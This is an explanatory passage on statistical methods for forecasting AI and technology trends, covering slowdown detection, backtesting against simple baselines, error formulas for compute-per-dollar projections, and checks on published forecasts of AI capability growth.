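The most important factor for an S-curve is how close the series has come to its ceiling. In this example, a logistic starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every year, with one record a year. The forecaster fits an exponential to the logarithms and checks whether a logistic fits significantly better. The table shows when the chance of detecting the slowdown reaches roughly 80% or more.

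| Error in each record | Records needed | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 39% |
| 10% | 8 | 56% |
| 20% | 9 | 72% |
| 30% | 10 | 84% |

With errors of 10%, the forecaster can detect the slowdown only after the inflection point, which comes between the seventh and eighth records. Detecting a slowdown takes less data than estimating where it will end.

Older records help a little by showing the initial growth rate more clearly. With errors of 10%, starting the series six years earlier would allow detection at 39% of the ceiling instead of 56%, which is one year sooner. Older records help only if the early growth rate was constant. If a series has a change point, as several AI measures seem to have in 2024, records from before it can mislead the forecaster about how fast the technology would now grow without a ceiling.

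More frequent records also help, provided their errors are independent. Two records per doubling, each with an error of 28%, are about as informative as one with an error of 20%.

Time horizons are among the noisiest measures. The interval for GPT-5 on the new suite implies an error of about 36%. METR's record-setting models arrived at about one and a half per doubling, so this case roughly matches the last row of the table. A plateau would therefore become clear only once the time horizon had passed about four-fifths of its ceiling. Newer models are even harder to measure. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which implies an error of about 66%.

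Scores on a single benchmark can be fairly precise, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their limit within one to three years, which leaves little time to observe a change of pace. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It found no acceleration on that benchmark, but acknowledged that it had little chance of detecting one with such a short series.

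## Testing a forecast against simpler ones

With series this short, several different curves will fit the same data. A forecaster can choose between them by checking which one would have predicted best from past dates. The full rolling-origin procedure is:

1. Pick a past date and set aside all data that appeared after it.
2. Fit the curve, or build the frontier, from the remaining data.
3. Forecast what came next, at distances chosen in advance, such as six months and two years.
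4. Compare the forecasts with the actual values. If the measure grows by large factors, compare logarithms.
5. Move the date forward and repeat until the data run out.
6. Put a simpler method through the same steps on the same dates, and compare the errors.

Setting aside later data is difficult because each update of the ECI also changes the old scores, so today's score for a 2024 model contains information from 2026. The forecaster needs a copy of the index saved at the time, or has to re-estimate it for each date using only the data available then.

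The number of forecasts can also mislead. A 20-year series gives 105 forecasts if each one uses the previous five yearly changes, but they overlap so much that one unusual year affects dozens of them.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

METR's time horizons make a convenient small test. The table shows three forecasts of each model's horizon, based on the new-suite estimates given earlier for the models before it. The first method assumes no change, and the second assumes growth from the latest horizon at the average rate since GPT-4. The third fits a parabola exactly to the logarithms of the last three horizons. All figures are in minutes.

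| Model to forecast | No change | Average growth since GPT-4 | Parabola | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 121 | 204 | 726 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 | 357 | 103 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 320 | 447 | 386 | 719 |

The forecasts typically miss by a factor of 1.2 for average growth, 1.8 for no change and 2.7 for the parabola. The parabola extrapolates the quick step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 into a lasting acceleration, and the later return to a normal pace into a collapse. Three forecasts are a very small sample. METR also made most of these estimates in 2026, so nobody could have produced the table's forecasts at the time. Still, the table shows that a curve can predict badly even when it fits its data perfectly.

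Adding an adjustable number to a curve can't worsen its best fit to past data, because the fitting program can set that number to zero. But the more flexible curve can also fit noise in the data, and the forecast then extends that noise into the future. Ge and colleagues judged their curves for METR's data by in-sample error because so few models were available. New models soon passed their curves' ceiling.

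In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found the same thing on a larger scale when they tested six formulas for the falling cost of 62 technologies. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter did worse than simpler ones at long range.

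### The baseline to beat

A good baseline is a constant exponential trend with random shocks. If y is the logarithm of the measure, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly growth and nₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year. Shocks are permanent in this baseline, so if a chip is 20% better than expected, all later forecasts rise by 20%. An ordinary regression would instead predict a return to the trend line.

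To estimate μ, the forecaster subtracts the first y from the last and divides by the number of years. The values in between don't affect the result, so an unusual first or last record can distort the rate.

Nagy and colleagues found that this kind of trend is hard to beat. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology, mostly in chemicals, energy and computer hardware. The most accurate formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. Production had grown exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. Their forecasts for AI chips would differ if production growth changed, because only Wright's law would predict a change in how fast costs fall.

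Nagy and colleagues also report that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Forecasters should also include a no-change baseline. In the five-year test by Sood and colleagues, it beat all three S-curves, and the exponential did worse than any of them. Many of the technologies in that test went years without improving, which has not happened recently with AI measures.

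TFDEA has a mixed record against simpler methods. It beat regression on fighter jets and, according to Tsai and colleagues, on wireless technologies, though that test had only four products. Regression was more accurate on battle tanks, missing the release dates of 11 tanks by an average of 3.3 years. Lim and Anderson's test on six datasets did not include a simpler method. The review also describes several new models that beat older methods, but their inventors ran the tests and had an interest in the result.

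### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong the baseline should be at each distance. If the shocks are independent and the record contains m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is in natural logarithms. The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging that rate. It grows with the square of the forecast distance because the mistake repeats every year, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast distance equals the length of the record. The fraction allows for estimating K from the same record.

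With five yearly changes, the typical error five years ahead is 4.5 times K. With 20 yearly changes, it is 2.6 times K.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead from only five yearly changes each. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to resemble each other, which makes them add up faster. With a correlation parameter θ, the term τ + τ²/m becomes

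[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They chose θ = 0.63 to match the observed errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence. It is more impressive that this one value worked for forecasts at nearly every distance from one to 20 years ahead. Errors also shrank as the record grew to 16 yearly changes, even though some technologies had change points.

The formula may still be slightly optimistic. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster with only part of each record could not have known which technologies would stall. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

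### An interval for compute per dollar

To use the formula for AI chips, a forecaster needs μ, K and m. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Over nine years, that gives μ = ln(37)/9 = 0.40, or 49% a year, the same rate that Epoch estimates for the period since 2023.

Two chips are too few to estimate K, the size of the yearly shocks, so the estimate here comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improved more erratically, with K roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate, which gives K = 0.325 for AI chips. Because K comes from other technologies, the calculation leaves out the fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3).

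For a forecast three years ahead, with m = 9 and θ = 0.63, the expression in τ equals 6.3. The standard error is 0.325 × √6.3 = 0.82, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a 90% interval of ±1.34 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 3.8 in either direction. The table shows compute per dollar as a multiple of its 2025 level. The last column compounds the ends of Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% and 66%.

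| Years ahead | Forecast | 90% interval with shocks | Compounding 36% to 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.9 to 13 | 2.5 to 4.6 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.1 to 51 | 4.7 to 13 |

Epoch's interval describes how fast compute per dollar grew in the past. Anyone who compounds it into the future assumes there will be no more shocks, which makes the forecast look far more certain than it is.

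The width of the interval depends heavily on K. The three-year interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 9 with the K from the transistor data, 0.24, and widen to between 0.7 and 16 with the K for memory chips, 0.38. The AI data also suggest large shocks. Epoch found growth of roughly 6% in one year and 91% in the next around the switch to Blackwell chips, which would imply a K of about 0.4.

A value below 1 means that a dollar buys less than in 2025. A shortage or a higher profit margin could cause that. But a series that records only the best value ever sold cannot fall below 1, so a forecaster using such a series should cut the interval off at 1.

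### Whether AI capabilities have accelerated

Epoch AI used an expanding version of the rolling-origin test to study whether AI progress has sped up. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. The candidates were:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
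- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that can speed up continuously, from a slightly bent line to a hyperbola

Epoch fitted each candidate curve to the early data, scored its predictions for later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cut-off ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the error over the next six months as its main score. It also repeated the analysis with different selections of models, such as only record-setters, and checked whether removing a single observation would change which curve scored best.

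A faster-than-linear trend predicted better than a single straight line on three of the four measures. Across those three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for.

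This is much better evidence than a good fit, but it has limits. Epoch could include separate lines for reasoning models only because it already knew that such models had appeared. The three measures that sped up are not independent, because they share many models and FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. None of the candidates was an S-curve, so the study doesn't test for a plateau. Several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well over six months but would differ enormously by 2030.

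The timing is also puzzling because, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, but reasoning models didn't appear until September. In METR's data, Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024.

A sudden jump could explain the early date. If the two halves of a fitted line have to meet, a jump in the data makes the fitted bend earlier. With slopes of 8 and 15 points per year, a jump of 3 points in September would put the bend 3/7 of a year earlier, in April. A forecaster should allow for a jump as well as a bend before using the date of a change point to identify its cause.

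### Change point or new segment

A forecaster can test whether a new kind of model caused a change of pace by fitting the old and new families separately. If the old family keeps its rate, a new segment has taken the lead, as in the example of the two chip families. If the old family speeds up on the same date, something has affected the whole frontier.

This requires data on models that didn't set records. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so a list of records can't show what happened to the older family.

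Their capability estimates allow a rough version of the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model in their list, scored 2.09 in February 2025. That gain of 0.41 units a year is only slightly more than the 0.35 for leading models before April 2024. Reasoning models improved by 0.55 units a year from o1 to GPT-5, and o1 was already well ahead of GPT-4.5. Epoch's later comparison also shows no acceleration in non-reasoning models, whose ECI scores rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

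The 2024 shift therefore looks more like a new segment than a change of pace inside an old one. But the rough test uses only two models from each family, and developers may have put less effort into the older kind of model once reasoning models worked. The label is also imprecise because, as Epoch points out, developers started using more computing power to produce answers and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at around the same time.

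Even a correct diagnosis would have come too late to predict the first jump, because there were no reasoning models to fit in early 2024. Once o1 and a few successors existed, a forecaster could have fitted a separate trend to them instead of waiting for the overall trend to change.

### How little data follows the 2024 shift

If a forecaster uses only the two and a half years of data from April 2024 to October 2026, the term τ²/m is 3.6 for a forecast three years ahead, so uncertainty about the trend adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do. Starting from December 2021, when Epoch's extended ECI series begins, would reduce the term to 1.9. But growth over that longer period averages about 11.6 points a year. If the true rate is now 15 points a year, a forecast based on the average will be about 10 points too low after three years.

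The short record also makes K hard to estimate. The formula's fraction, (m − 1)/(m − 3), is usable only with at least four yearly changes, and the new period won't have four until April 2028.

False alarms are common with so few models. In simulations, the false-alarm rate of Ho and colleagues' procedure averaged 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If half of all periods contained a real acceleration and the procedure caught every one, a detection would be right 72% of the time. If only one period in five contained a real acceleration, that would fall to 40%. The simulations also assume a single abrupt change, but Ho and colleagues say that real accelerations may be more gradual.

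The choice of measure can decide whether a change point appears. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design and interpret machine-learning experiments. One of its measures is how many times less computing power a model needs than the best human expert to reach the same score. Among leading models, this ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. Another measure, which compares final scores and ignores the computing power used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

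Both results come from the same experiments. They may differ because extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, so a model can reach the expert's score much sooner without finishing far ahead. Before looking for a change point, a forecaster has to decide whether speed or the final result matters more.

The 95% interval for the faster doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which means growth by a factor of 5 to 130 over a year, before allowing for future shocks. The pace may also have changed again since then. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but also that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

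### A checklist for other people's forecasts

A reader can check most forecasts without repeating the analysis. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits an exponential to METR's 80% time horizons for ten GPT models and extends it to the end of 2030. The table applies six checks to this projection.

| Check | What to look for | The GPT projection |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A fixed definition and a scale that suits the method | Suitable: time horizons have a true zero |
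| Ceiling | Evidence from outside the data, or a reason to expect none during the forecast | Assumes no ceiling before 2031 |
| Segments | A grouping rule chosen before seeing the growth rates, preferably based on how products work | Includes models with "gpt" in their names, so it leaves out OpenAI's o3 |
| Hold-out error | Errors from several past dates, at the same distance as the forecast | None: the line uses all ten models |
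| Baseline | Errors of no-change and constant-growth forecasts on the same dates | The projection is itself a constant-growth trend, with no comparison |
| Interval | A stated confidence level that covers future shocks as well as the past growth rate | The method produces a single line |

The naming rule matters because five of the ten models are versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and May 2024, while the omitted reasoning models came out when progress sped up.

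A reader can also put a rough interval around the forecast. The data cover 6.8 years, and the projection extends 5.1 years beyond them. Even if the yearly shocks were independent and no larger than those for memory chips, the 90% interval for the end of 2030 would run from less than one-sixth to more than six times the projected value.
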